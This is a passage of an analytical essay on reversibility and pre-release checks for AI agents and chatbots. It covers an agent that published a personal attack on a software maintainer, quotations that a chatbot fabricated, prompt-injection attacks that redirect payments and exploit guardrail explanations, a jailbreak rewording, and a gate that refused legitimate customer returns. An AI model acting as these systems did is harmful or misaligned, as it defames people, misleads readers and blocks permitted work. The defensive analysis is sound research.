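None of these checks would have been automatic. The agent published the attack with the same command it would use to publish a harmless post about code, and the operator had been encouraging blog updates. A gate like the one Metere describes, which looks up the type of operation, would therefore have had to hold every post for approval or let them all through. To stop only this post, a person or a program would have had to read it. The attack would not have been very hard to recognize, since the post named a private individual in its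 title and speculated about his motives. But the operator, who describes giving the agent "very little guidance", might have approved it without reading it.

Whichever model the agent ran on, it did not refuse to write the post. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse such a request on their own websites. But an agent's model may never receive such a request. This one may have been working from a general instruction to respond as it liked and an instruction in its personality file to push back.

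An unpublished draft can still do harm. An OpenClaw agent starts each session without memory of the last one and reads its own files to find out what it was doing and how it should behave. The log ends with lessons such as "Fight back", and if the agent had saved those in its personality file, they could have shaped what it did next without any human reading them. The change could still be reversed if somebody had kept the earlier version and noticed the difference, but by the operator's own account, nobody was keeping track.

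### The apologies and the shutdown

The agent apologised in the pull request's discussion and in a new blog post, and Shambaugh mentioned both in his first account of the affair on February 12. He describes them as apologies for the agent's behaviour, but Caponetto's account of retraction would require the agent to withdraw its claim that he was prejudiced. The log, including its advice not to "accept discrimination quietly", stayed on the blog, so the agent had not taken the accusation back by Kukla's stricter standard. The apology seems to have helped the agent's reputation at least as much as Shambaugh's. One commenter on his blog cited it as proof that the agent had taken responsibility, and blamed the affair on discrimination against AI.

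The operator apologised too, but conditionally: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh had already described the harm in public. The operator stayed anonymous, so it is hard to hold them to the apology.

The agent kept running for six days after the attack. Then its GitHub profile announced that it would "cease all activity indefinitely", and the operator deleted its virtual machine and server. The deletion prevented further attacks by that agent, but it could not remove a page that GitHub hosted. The deletion was also irreversible. The operator wrote that it left the agent's internal structure "unrecoverable", and it probably destroyed the best evidence of how the personality file had changed and what instructions the agent had received. Shambaugh had publicly asked for the file's history.

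None of these sources mentions anyone deleting the original attack, and it appears to have stayed online. According to The Decoder, Shambaugh asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account as a public record. He needed the post to prove what had happened, and he had reproduced long passages from it in his reply. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, linked to that reply the day it appeared, and by the time the AI Incident Database republished Shambaugh's follow-up, no single person could have withdrawn every copy.

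It is less clear what a search for Shambaugh's name returns. He worried that an employer's chatbot might find the attack and describe him as a bigot. When he asked several chatbots to research the affair, their safety filters often ended the conversation. Readers of his blog suggested this happened because people had filled the agent's pages with a string of characters that makes Claude refuse to continue. If so, we can learn little from the refusals about how a chatbot would treat an ordinary person whose attacker's page contained no such string.

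### Ars Technica withdraws its article

The news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed several sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. His blog blocks AI programs, so he guessed that someone had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had made them up when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica took the article down and later admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. The reporter apologised and accepted responsibility.

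This was the most complete retraction in the affair. The publisher publicly withdrew its own false statements under its own name. Shambaugh praised the response as an example of reputation keeping people honest, since readers knew whom to blame and left more than 1,300 comments under the statement.

The retraction still caused one problem because Ars Technica said that the story had not met its standards but did not say clearly which part was false. Some readers concluded that the attack on Shambaugh had not happened as he described. Removing the whole article had cast doubt on the true parts too, so he asked Ars Technica to restore the text and explain exactly why it had retracted it. His request fits the experiments on corrections, in which explaining what went wrong worked better than a bare denial.

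The fabricated quotations also survive. Shambaugh wrote a post that linked to an archived copy of the article and repeated one of the quotations to disown it. Longterm Wiki copied that post in March. The quotation does him no obvious harm, since it expresses roughly what he thinks, but he can't remove it from the record.

### Who could have recovered

Shambaugh recovered well. He wrote that his reply had worked "for now", and later told an online forum that the affair had upended his life but probably would not do lasting damage. *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, in the May–June issue of Actuarial Review, presented him as a hero to a profession that uses his software. His reputation may even be better than it was in January, but that would not undo the disruption to his life.

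This is evidence against the idea that a published attack must do permanent harm, but it comes from someone with unusual advantages. Shambaugh knew at once that the author was a program and not an obsessive stranger who might come to his house. He already used coding agents and understood how OpenClaw worked. He had removed his personal details from data brokers' sites and frozen his credit reports, and he could spend hours writing a reply the same day. The GitHub discussion was public, so anyone who doubted him could check why he had closed the pull request. Journalists were interested partly because they had not seen an agent do this before, and they will be less interested in later cases.

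Even with these advantages, he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to the agent's post instead of to his reply or the full discussion. This is only his impression, and people who agreed with the agent may have been more likely to link to its post. But if he is right, the share was higher than a quarter among people who had read only the attack. That group is the best guide to what would happen to someone who could not reply, or whose reply nobody read.

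Some of those commenters may not have believed anything false. A person could know every fact and still think that matplotlib should judge code regardless of who wrote it. Shambaugh could correct a false account of his motives, but his explanations could not be expected to settle that disagreement. The maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have merged the code anyway, but that decision did not resolve the objection to their policy.

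An attack on someone less well known might attract fewer readers. Much of the audience for the attack on Shambaugh came from the controversy about it, including his own reply, while a post about an unknown person might sit on an obscure blog for years. Fewer people would believe it, but the person might not learn of it in time to object. If the only reader were an employer checking a job applicant's name, the applicant might be turned down without hearing why.

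## Reversibility Classes: a scheme that rates agents' tool calls

MJ Rathbun's operator could have required the agent to ask before publishing anything, but software can enforce such a rule only if it can identify which commands publish. In November 2026 Waghmare and Sufi released Reversibility Classes, a scheme that gives each of an agent's tool calls one of five ratings according to how fully someone could recover from it. Other researchers proposed their own ratings the same year. These schemes generally rate an email an agent sends but not a chatbot's reply to its user, even if the words are the same.

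### Five classes and their permissions

| Class | What recovery would take | What the agent may do by default |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside changes | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
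| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No action would recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

A person can still authorise an R4 action. In the released software, a gate requests approval before every R2, R3 or R4 call, and the agent's existing rules govern all other calls.

Each rating assumes a principal, the party whose existing powers can be used for recovery. A call is rated R1 if it meets all three of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the principal can write that state back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log of everything an agent did might supply the record, but the principal would still need the power to write the old state back.

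Any intended delivery of content to outsiders is in R4 because of the condition about them, even if the sender can delete the message. A company that uses the scheme may lower some other ratings by taking precautions. For example, an edit to a private file moves to R1 if the software confirms beforehand that it has saved a copy. The scheme doesn't let anyone lower the rating for a disclosure, because saving a copy doesn't help undo it.

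The rule covers delivery only when it is the purpose of the call. Suppose an agent moves a meeting and the calendar automatically emails everyone invited. The scheme would rate this call by how easily the agent could move the meeting back, and treat the emails as incidental. This is hard to reconcile with the condition about outsiders, because a guest who reads an automatic notice knows its contents just as well as one who reads a personal email. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

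### How reliable the ratings are

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. They put 333 tools in R0 (no change), 115 in R4 (irreversible), and 88 in the three classes in between. By this count, more than half of the tools that change anything are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi describe the ratings as draft judgments made with the help of AI.

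To check the ratings, Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Of these, 75 matched the draft ratings, 67 were higher and six were lower. This was a weak test because Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Waghmare and Sufi say the review does not count as independent agreement.

The review still shows that the scheme is hard to apply between its two extremes. Sufi agreed with 28 of the 34 drafts in R0 and 30 of the 34 in R4, but with only 17 of the 80 in the classes between. Some disagreements came from different assumptions about who could carry out a recovery and whether an outsider might have noticed the change. Someone who counts every possible observer will give more tools a high rating.

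Developers can also label their own tools, for instance as read-only. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes and compared them with their draft list for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, and for 61 of those the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask. Ten tools that developers had labelled read-only were in R4 on the draft list. Neither source is known to be correct, so the comparison mainly shows that a developer's label is a poor substitute for thinking about recovery.

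For some tools, no single rating is right. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the browser tab, then reopened it to try to recover the text. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored an unsaved draft from an editor with formatting. An agent that closes a tab can therefore permanently destroy someone's unread draft or do no damage, depending on the page and the browser.

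### Replaying recorded attacks

They then replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where their gate would have stopped it. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and they could identify the tool call responsible in 29 of the 47. The gate would have asked for approval before all 29 calls. A simpler rule, which asks before any call that writes something, would have asked before 18 of them.

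All 11 additional catches depend on how the gate treats loading a web page. Once an agent has read some data, the gate assigns R4 to any later call that could send data out, including loading a web page, unless somebody has approved the destination in advance. If the gate treats page loads as ordinary reading instead, it catches 18, the same number as the simpler rule. The stricter treatment seems reasonable, because loading a page sends its address to an outside server, and an attacker can trick an agent into putting private text in that address.

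On the 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run and nine times more in total than the simpler rule. The agent completed its task in 770 of these runs, and only 119 of those would have gone through without interruption. Metere's warning that people start to approve requests without looking applies here too.

The replay cannot show whether anyone would have refused the dangerous calls, or what the agent would have done after a refusal. Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that the gate reduces harm in real use. They also note that the results come from one model and that ratings go out of date as tools change.

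### Other schemes from 2026

| Scheme | An email to an outsider | A chat reply |
|---|---|---|
| Waghmare and Sufi | R4, irreversible | No rating |
| Metere | Irreversible | No rating |
| Zhai and colleagues | Compensable, by a correction | Single-turn chat is outside their definition of an agent |
| *POLAR* | Recovery score of 0 | Skips the check |

Metere rates public posts as irreversible too. His basic list of nine capabilities that a gate should control includes posting to an outside channel and making a payment, but not replying to the user. He also proposes testing whether a gate has worked by comparing the approved actions with the changes that occurred, by type and target. If a person approves an email to a customer and the agent sends that customer a false one, the gate still passes the test. Metere lists this among the test's limits and says that catching it would take a separate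 check on the content.

The scheme in *POLAR* searches for a sequence of actions that would undo a proposed call. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, and the sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The software refuses the call if the sequence scores below 0.8. Any action with an external side effect scores 0, including sending a message, emailing a certificate and transferring a customer to a human agent.

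Under this rule, the software blocked 1,745 calls in tests of simulated airline, retail and telecom services, 833 of them because of external effects. In the retail tests, it often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may have good reason to request. With one model, gpt-oss-120B, the average score for completed retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The paper gives refusals of legitimate requests as a plausible explanation for the drop. Nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the tests don't show how much harm the refusals prevented.

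The full design also has a component that sorts requests before the reversibility check. Requests that the model can answer with text alone skip the check. The tests did not use this component, but the tested version checked only calls that change something, so ordinary answers went unchecked there too.

In their tests, Zhai and colleagues rated sending an article to an editor as compensable and publishing it as irreversible. They classify the agent's written reasoning as part of its context, which software can always cut back. But they want the agent to show its work to the user continuously, so the user can step in when something looks wrong.

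Those two choices fit together badly. Suppose the agent writes that a restaurant is full, and the user, who is watching, phones a different one. The software can later remove the sentence from the agent's context, but the user has already acted on it. Removing it may even make things worse, because the agent then has no record of what it said and is less likely to correct it.

### What the ratings leave out

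Waghmare and Sufi's scheme rates tool calls, so it gives no rating to the false refund rule that Air Canada's chatbot displayed to Jake Moffatt in a chat window. If an AI agent at the airline had emailed him the same rule, the scheme would have put that call in R4, even though he would have bought the same two tickets either way.

The measurements also leave out what agents say. More than half of the runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed come from a test in which an agent also talks with a simulated customer. Their gate checks only tool calls, so nothing the agent told a customer could have triggered a request for approval.

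Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending a customer an email. R4 tools make up a much larger share of Waghmare and Sufi's list, but the two figures are compatible because the list counts each tool once, however often agents use it. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's study were for software engineering. The study did not count Claude's written answers, so the 0.8% doesn't measure how often those had lasting effects.

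Some of the riskier groups of calls in that study mainly gave people information. On average, Claude, which did the scoring, rated the risk of retrieving and displaying patients' medical records at 4.4 out of 10. It rated responding to fire emergencies and providing fire safety information at 3.6, the same as installing fixes on a live website. These scores are rough, but they suggest that displaying text can be as risky as changing a system.

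One reason to concentrate on tool calls is that other filters can check text. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that decides which tools an agent may use and leaves judging content and detecting harmful text to those filters. Another reason is that tool calls have been less safe than text. *Mind the GAP* (2026) argues that a model's safety in text does not carry over to its tool calls, and *SayDo* found the same for some models controlling a robot arm. Neither reason implies that a text reply is easier to undo than a tool call.

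*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that approves or rejects each response as well as each tool call. It checks whether the operator or the user authorised the effect, but not whether anyone could reverse it.

### Three reasons to exempt a chat reply

A reply isn't exempt from rating just because the user asked for it. When a user tells an agent to email a supplier, the email is still in R4. Waghmare and Sufi treat permission and reversibility as separate matters, so a request can justify an irreversible action without making it reversible. A user who asks for an answer also hasn't asked for a false one, and can't consent on behalf of third parties. When the journalist Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, the answer accused Mark Walters, who had made no request, of embezzlement.

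The request matters in practice because the person who would approve the reply is also its audience. A user can approve an email before it goes to somebody else, but has to read a reply to approve it, and by then the software has delivered it. The usual remedy for an R4 action, asking the user, therefore doesn't work for replies. Somebody else, such as an employee of the company that runs the chatbot, would have to approve the reply, or a program would have to check it. This explains why designers leave replies out of a system built on asking the user, but it does not show that replies are harmless.

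The second possible reason is that the user can check the answer. Riehl did so and came to no harm. Moffatt could have checked by opening a link, but had no reason to think it necessary. Anthropic notes that people can test software fairly easily, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. People often turn to a chatbot in those fields because they lack the knowledge to do the work themselves, which also makes the answer hard for them to check. Checking also can't undo a disclosure, and a customer who confirms a confidential figure becomes more certain of it. People who receive emails can check them too, so this reason would also exempt emails.

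The best reason is that only the user reads the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot works for the user, as a personal assistant does, the user is the principal and not an outsider, so the condition that no outsider has seen the change still holds. This settles who counts as an outsider in a conversation, which Waghmare and Sufi's rule leaves unclear. It also fits the ordinary view that an assistant's private report to an employer is not a publication.

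But many chatbots work for somebody else. Air Canada's chatbot acted for the airline and intentionally delivered content to Moffatt, an outsider, so the scheme's definitions would put its reply in R4 if the scheme rated replies. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) describes a test in which a model working for a company writes a reply to a customer that quotes a confidential score. A gateway that checks the model's tool calls blocks the reply before the customer sees it. If a company let the model answer customers directly in a chat window, this kind of gateway would have no tool call to block.

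Someone else can sometimes read a conversation that looks private. Man and colleagues consider a user who asks an agent to adjust a rent payment to match the landlord's notice. An attacker has inserted an instruction in the notice to send the money to a new account, and a guardrail rejects the payment. If the guardrail explains that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the attacker can read the explanation and forge the missing record, and the next attempt succeeds.

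They measured how much such explanations help attackers. Attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time when the guardrail gave no useful explanation, and 39.3% when it explained its refusals according to hand-written rules. With a guardrail that had learned from simulated attacks what to leave out, the rate was 31.1%, and agents under attack completed 9.8 percentage points more of their legitimate tasks than with the guardrail that gave no useful explanation. Refusals are among the most harmless text a chatbot produces, yet their wording changed how often money or data went to the wrong place. The company can change its rule afterwards, but the attacker will still know the old one.

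So the exemption is sound, at least with respect to disclosure, for a personal assistant that reports privately to its user. It is much harder to justify for a company's public chatbot, whose replies should get the same rating as the company's emails.

### What rating replies would involve

A company that put every reply to a customer in R4 would need a person to approve each one, which would defeat the purpose of having a chatbot. The retail results from *POLAR* show that a blanket rule about external effects quickly gets in the way of ordinary service. A workable scheme would have to put different replies in different classes.

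Waghmare and Sufi's scheme can rate calls to the same tool differently depending on their details, including the wording of a message. But the scheme never lowers the rating of a disclosure, so a reply that gives the shop's opening hours would still be rated R4, the same as one that reveals a stranger's medical history.

*SPIDES* (2026), a design for agents that use a web browser, has a more promising rule. It tracks who may read each piece of information and groups tools that only send data out separately. Such a tool may run without the user's approval if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent's decision, or if the information goes only to people allowed to read it. Applied to chat, the second test would let the chatbot show a customer's booking to that customer but to no one else.

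The first test suits chat less well because it guards against attackers, and a chatbot can quote a confidential score to the wrong customer even when no attacker is involved. The test of who may read the information would have to apply to every reply.

Even then, the rule would cover only disclosure. None of these ratings depends on whether a message is true, so an accurate email and a false one are in the same class. Air Canada's answer to Moffatt contained nothing secret and went to the person who asked for it, so a rule about who may read what would have allowed it.

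## Holding text back: filters, confirmations and court orders

To stop an answer like the one Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt, a person or program has to check the text itself before it does harm. The check can happen while the model is generating, before the reply appears on screen, before an agent sends a message, or before a reader acts on what they read.

### Why a system that can undo its own work still has to wait

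Computer scientists met this problem long before chatbots, in programs that run on many machines at once. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues describe how such programs recover from a crash. Each process regularly saves its state and restarts from a saved state if it fails. If it sent a message after that save, the process that received the message must also return to an earlier state, or it will have received a message that no process sent. These rollbacks can spread until the whole computation restarts from the beginning.

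When a system returns to an earlier state after a failure, the outside world can't go back with it. A printer can't unprint a character, and a cash machine can't recover the money it gave to a customer. So before the system releases any output, it must make sure it can recover the state that produced that output, whatever fails later. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the output commit problem. Solving it delays both the waiting output and the rest of the system.

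Gmail's "Undo Send" button also depends on delay. Google holds each email for up to 30 seconds before sending it, and the button cancels the email during that time.

A human reader is part of the outside world in this sense, because a person can't be restored to a state saved before reading a false report, as an agent can after reading one from another agent. The comparison is limited, though. A system can release its output with confidence once it has saved its state, but holding a chatbot's reply for an hour makes a company no surer that the reply is true unless someone or something checks it in the meantime.

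### Discarding a bad start

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) write in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* that "there is no taking back tokens that have been generated," but they go on to describe a way to discard them. A model that has begun a harmful reply tends to continue it, because each new word depends on the earlier ones. The researchers trained models to produce a reset marker when a reply becomes harmful and then start again. Software deletes the marker and everything before it, so the user receives only the second attempt.

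The researchers first showed the models harmful openings followed by the marker and a safe reply, without training them to produce the openings. Llama-3-8B then reset on only 0.2% of the test prompts. In the second stage, the researchers trained the models on pairs of replies. In some pairs, the better reply reset after a harmful opening and the worse one carried on. In others, the better reply was safe throughout and the worse one abandoned a safe opening for a harmful reply. After this stage, Llama reset on 49.9% of the prompts.

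The test consisted of 1,033 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. Adding resets to the training reduced the share of unsafe replies from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama and from 10.8% to 6.1% for the smaller Gemma-2-2B. (The paper's abstract gives Llama's starting figure as 6.1%.) The difference was larger with ten attempts at each prompt. The ordinary Llama model gave at least one unsafe reply to 66% of prompts, compared with 16% for the version that could reset.

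Resetting also helped against deliberate attacks. When an attacker wrote the first words of the model's reply, such as an agreement to help, the attack succeeded 85% of the time against the ordinary Llama model and 2.6% of the time against the one that could reset. But an attack that automatically refines long, manipulative prompts still succeeded 37% of the time against the model that could reset, and Zhang and colleagues say that all the models they tested are far from robust enough.

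Llama reset on half of the prompts, although without resets it would have given unsafe answers to only about one in twenty, so many of the resets probably discarded a harmless opening. On these prompts, the resets delayed the first word of the final reply by about a second on average and reduced the system's useful output by 12%. The models almost never reset on ordinary questions. A false alarm at this stage does little harm because nobody has read the discarded text.

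That is only true if the software has not displayed the text yet. A reset can come at any point, so any word might still be removed until the reply is finished. A product that displays words as the model generates them would show the harmful opening and then remove it. To prevent this, it would have to hold back the text until the whole reply is finished, which usually takes much longer than a second.

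*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) objects that restarting is wasteful if only one sentence in several pages is bad. It lets the model go back to any earlier point and replace what follows. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model names the type of violation and then produces a marker for how far to step back. A possible compromise is to limit each step back to 100 words, so that the software could hold only the last 100 words and display everything before them.

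These methods are likely to work less well for falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues point out that a harmful reply is often easy to recognise once it is written, while an invented fact may not be. The models Yang and Jia tested acknowledged at most about a quarter of their own wrong answers. A model that had confused Ashley MacIsaac with another man of the same surname would probably finish the sentence without a reset.

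### Filters that read along

A separate filter can check the whole reply before the user sees any of it, or check the text as it appears. Waiting for the whole reply gives the filter more context but leaves the user looking at an empty screen. If a model generates 50 words a second, a 300-word reply takes six seconds.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of the second kind, which Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A simple formula, called a probe, scores each conversation using numbers the model has already computed to generate the text. If the score is high, a small language model also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. If the combined score is too high, the system blocks the rest of the reply.

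An earlier version of the system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to the computing required. The new version flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial alongside the live product. It needs 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of filters. If those filters added 23%, the new version adds less than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues measured computing rather than delay, but a probe that runs while the model generates should add very little delay.

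The 0.05% includes correct flags as well as mistakes, so at most 0.05% of queries in that trial were wrongly blocked. The filter also seems hard to bypass. In about 1,736 hours of trying, testers found one serious weakness but no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

However, the user may have read or copied streamed text before the filter reacts. This matters less for weapons, because half a set of instructions is often useless. The probe's design suits that kind of harm. A dangerous reply may open exactly like a harmless one, so Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe so that it could score such an opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not block a reply. In tests on recorded attacks, they counted an attack as stopped if the filter flagged it at any point, which they acknowledge may understate how often attacks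 succeed.

The false sentence "Ashley MacIsaac is a convicted sex offender" is only about ten tokens long, so a filter that averages over 16 tokens might not react until the sentence was complete. Blocking the rest of the paragraph would then not help MacIsaac. Holding text back one sentence at a time would be a sensible compromise, since a 25-word sentence takes half a second to generate at 50 words a second. The filter would still need some way to find out that a sentence is false.

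A filter may also need to see the question. In one attack on the earlier version, a user asked how to capture "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", and the model described how to make hydrochloric acid without naming it. The new filter reads questions and answers together, which made such attacks harder. A defamation filter would need to do the same. One of the Munich overviews about Verlagshaus24 began with "Yes", which is damaging only to a reader who knows that the search was about a scam.

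### Asking before sending

When an agent writes to somebody else, its user can read the message before it goes out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all recognise that sending is risky, but they have different rules about when an agent must ask the user first.

| Product | Before the agent sends a message |
|---|---|
| Claude Cowork and Claude in Chrome | Asks in manual mode, screens the action itself in automatic mode, sends without a check if the user has chosen to skip approvals |
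| ChatGPT with connected apps | Depends on the permission level, and may ask or refuse if the action seems risky |
| ChatGPT with Apple Messages | Asks the user to approve the message and the recipients by default |
| Gemini Spark and auto browse in Chrome | Designed to ask |

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* gives sending messages as an example of an action that is hard to undo, and advises users to switch to manual approval for it. This is only advice, whereas permanently deleting a file needs the user's permission in every mode. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* forbids Claude from permanently deleting emails. Its list of actions that always need permission includes changing permission settings and entering sensitive information, but not sending an email.

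This seems backwards, because a user with a backup can restore a deleted file but can't take back an email that someone has read. A practical case for it is that people ask agents to send routine messages much more often than to destroy files, so Metere's warning about careless approvals applies more to messages.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude in automatic mode checks its own actions for risk and for hidden instructions, such as text on a web page that tells it to reveal private data. An email to the right customer that misstates the refund rule contains no such instruction and might well pass. The user remains responsible for anything Claude sends or publishes. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* advises developers to have a human confirm decisions that may have meaningful consequences.

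According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the company has withdrawn its earlier ChatGPT agent and now directs users to ChatGPT Work. This product is designed to ask before taking any action that could be hard to reverse or could create a real-world commitment, such as a booking or payment, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Users still have to approve such actions on websites they have allowed the agent to visit.

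OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists emails, messages, comments and invitations among the connected-app actions that may need extra review, but some users can choose to allow all actions for a particular app. The approval rule for Apple Messages, which comes from an August 20 release note by OpenAI (2026), is particularly useful because a correct message sent to the wrong person can do as much damage as a false one.

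Google's rules cover text most directly. *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* says the agent is designed to ask before it sends communications or submits web forms, which presumably includes posting a comment. *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* has similar rules and adds that the agent may hand control to the user for payments, new accounts and terms of service. Google says these safeguards do not guarantee protection.

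To undo something Spark has done in Google's office software, the user follows a link and makes the change there. This works for a calendar entry but not for an email that has already arrived.

Even a careful user can catch only the mistakes they can recognise. If the chief of the Sipekne'katik First Nation had asked an agent to write to MacIsaac about his convictions, a confirmation box would not have helped, because the chief believed the convictions were real.

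### Checking before anyone relies on it

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Ordinary chatbots and search summaries are usually outside this class. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able "to otherwise disregard, override or reverse the output" and to stop the system.

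Suppose a system recommends that a company reject an applicant. A recruiter can disregard the recommendation, or override it by inviting the applicant to an interview. Both are easy until the company sends the rejection. Reversing the decision after that may mean withdrawing the rejection, which does the applicant little good if somebody else already has the job. Article 14 sets no time limit, so the power to reverse an output is useful only if the company waits long enough before acting on it.

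The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This is a modest requirement, since Moffatt could have known about automation bias and still had no reason to doubt an airline's statement about its own fares.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people from a distance, for instance by their faces. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The system may still display the match before then, which makes sense if the first people to see it are trained staff who expect errors. But the requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in those fields could be especially serious.

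A public chatbot rarely has readers like these, because its first reader is usually the person who wants to use the answer.

### A billion replies a day

Suppose a company's chatbot gives a billion replies a day and that one in 10,000 would cause harm. That makes 100,000 harmful replies and 999.9 million good ones. The company's filter misses 5% of the harmful replies and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the good ones. The 5% is invented. The 0.05% is the total flag rate from Anthropic's trial, so it is probably too high for a weapons filter, but it is probably too low for a filter for falsehoods, which are much harder to detect.

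The table compares this filter with a stricter one and with a weaker one such as a company might build to catch falsehoods.

| Filter | Harmful replies missed | Good replies blocked | Harmful replies shown per day | Good replies blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 5% | 0.05% | 5,000 | 499,950 |
| Stricter | 1% | 0.38% | 1,000 | 3,799,620 |
| Weaker | 30% | 1% | 30,000 | 9,999,000 |

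In the main example, the filter blocks about five good replies for every harmful one it stops, because good replies are so common that even a tiny error rate affects many of them. The stricter filter stops 4,000 more harmful replies but also blocks 3.3 million more good ones. If harmful replies were ten times as common, about two thirds of the replies blocked in the main example would be harmful.

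The filter may still be worth using despite these numbers, because wrongly blocking a reply is usually easier to correct than wrongly releasing one. The company can release a blocked reply later, and the user can often rephrase the question, but the company can't withdraw a reply that someone has read. Urgent questions are an exception, because a late answer may be useless.

If a person had to approve every reply and each took 30 seconds to read, a billion replies a day would take 8.3 million hours to review. With eight-hour shifts, the company would need about 1.04 million reviewers at work every day, or nearly 1.5 million employees if each worked five days a week. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to $167 million a day, or about $61 billion a year, which is 17 cents per reply. Requiring two reviewers for each reply, as the EU does for biometric matches, would double the cost.

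In thirty seconds, a reviewer can notice an insult or a recipe for poison, but can't find out whether MacIsaac has a criminal record. If each reply took ten minutes to check, wages would total $1.2 trillion a year. Users would also have to wait for the reviewer, who would read everything they asked.

The reviewers might not be very good at catching harmful replies either. Each would read 960 replies in a shift and see a harmful one about once every ten working days, and few people stay alert for something that rare.

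It would be cheaper to have people review only the replies that the filter blocks. In the main example, the filter blocks 594,950 replies a day, and reviewing them would take about 620 people and cost $36 million a year. The reviewers could release most of the good replies, though some would arrive too late to be useful. They would not see the 5,000 harmful replies that the filter missed.

### Why American courts rarely stop speech in advance

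A government could also order a company to hold text back. In the United States, an official order that forbids speech in advance is a prior restraint, and courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In the leading case, Near v. Minnesota (1931), a state court had shut down a newspaper that accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court reversed the decision and said that falsely accused officials could sue for libel afterwards. It still allowed prior restraint in a few exceptional cases, including publication of troop movements in wartime, obscenity and incitement to violence.

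Judges have given several reasons for preferring to punish speech after publication rather than block it beforehand. A judge ruling before publication has to guess at effects that a later court can examine. A restraint also stops everyone from hearing the speech, while a speaker who faces only the threat of a lawsuit can still choose to publish. Even a short delay can matter. In 1971, court orders kept the New York Times from publishing its articles on the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, for about two weeks until the Supreme Court lifted the orders.

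Restraints are also easy to impose and hard to challenge. A censor has more reason to forbid a doubtful text than to allow it. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court therefore required film censors to decide quickly, go to court and prove their case there. Courts can generally jail a person for disobeying an order even if the order turns out to have been unconstitutional. The Supreme Court applied this rule in Walker v. City of Birmingham (1967) when it upheld the convictions of civil rights marchers, including Martin Luther King Jr.

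English and American judges traditionally refused to forbid a libel, partly because they thought damages paid afterwards were an adequate remedy. Experiments on corrections give some reason to doubt this, because a falsehood often keeps some influence after people learn the truth. Damages may still be the better choice, because an order issued too early can suppress a true statement.

Many of these objections weaken once a court has found at trial that a particular statement is false and defamatory. Courts disagree about how much a judge may then forbid. In Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen (2007), a woman had told people that a neighbouring bar sold drugs and served tainted food. The California Supreme Court held that a judge could forbid her to repeat the statements found defamatory at trial. But the order could not cover other people without evidence that they were involved, or stop her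 from complaining to the authorities.

The Texas Supreme Court was stricter in Kinney v. Barnes (2014), which concerned an accusation posted on a company's website. It held that a judge could order the company to delete a statement found to be defamatory, but could not forbid the company from repeating it. The court reasoned that the same words might be true or harmless at another time or in another context.

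The Texas rule would not stop a chatbot from generating the accusation again. The California rule fits chatbots better because it covers repetition, as the Munich injunction against Google did. But American judges try to limit such orders to statements a court has examined, and a language model can reword an accusation in ways the order may not cover. A broader order might make a company block every reply that contains both MacIsaac's name and the words "sex offender". That would also block the correction he needs, "Ashley MacIsaac is not a sex offender".

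### What applies to a company's own filter

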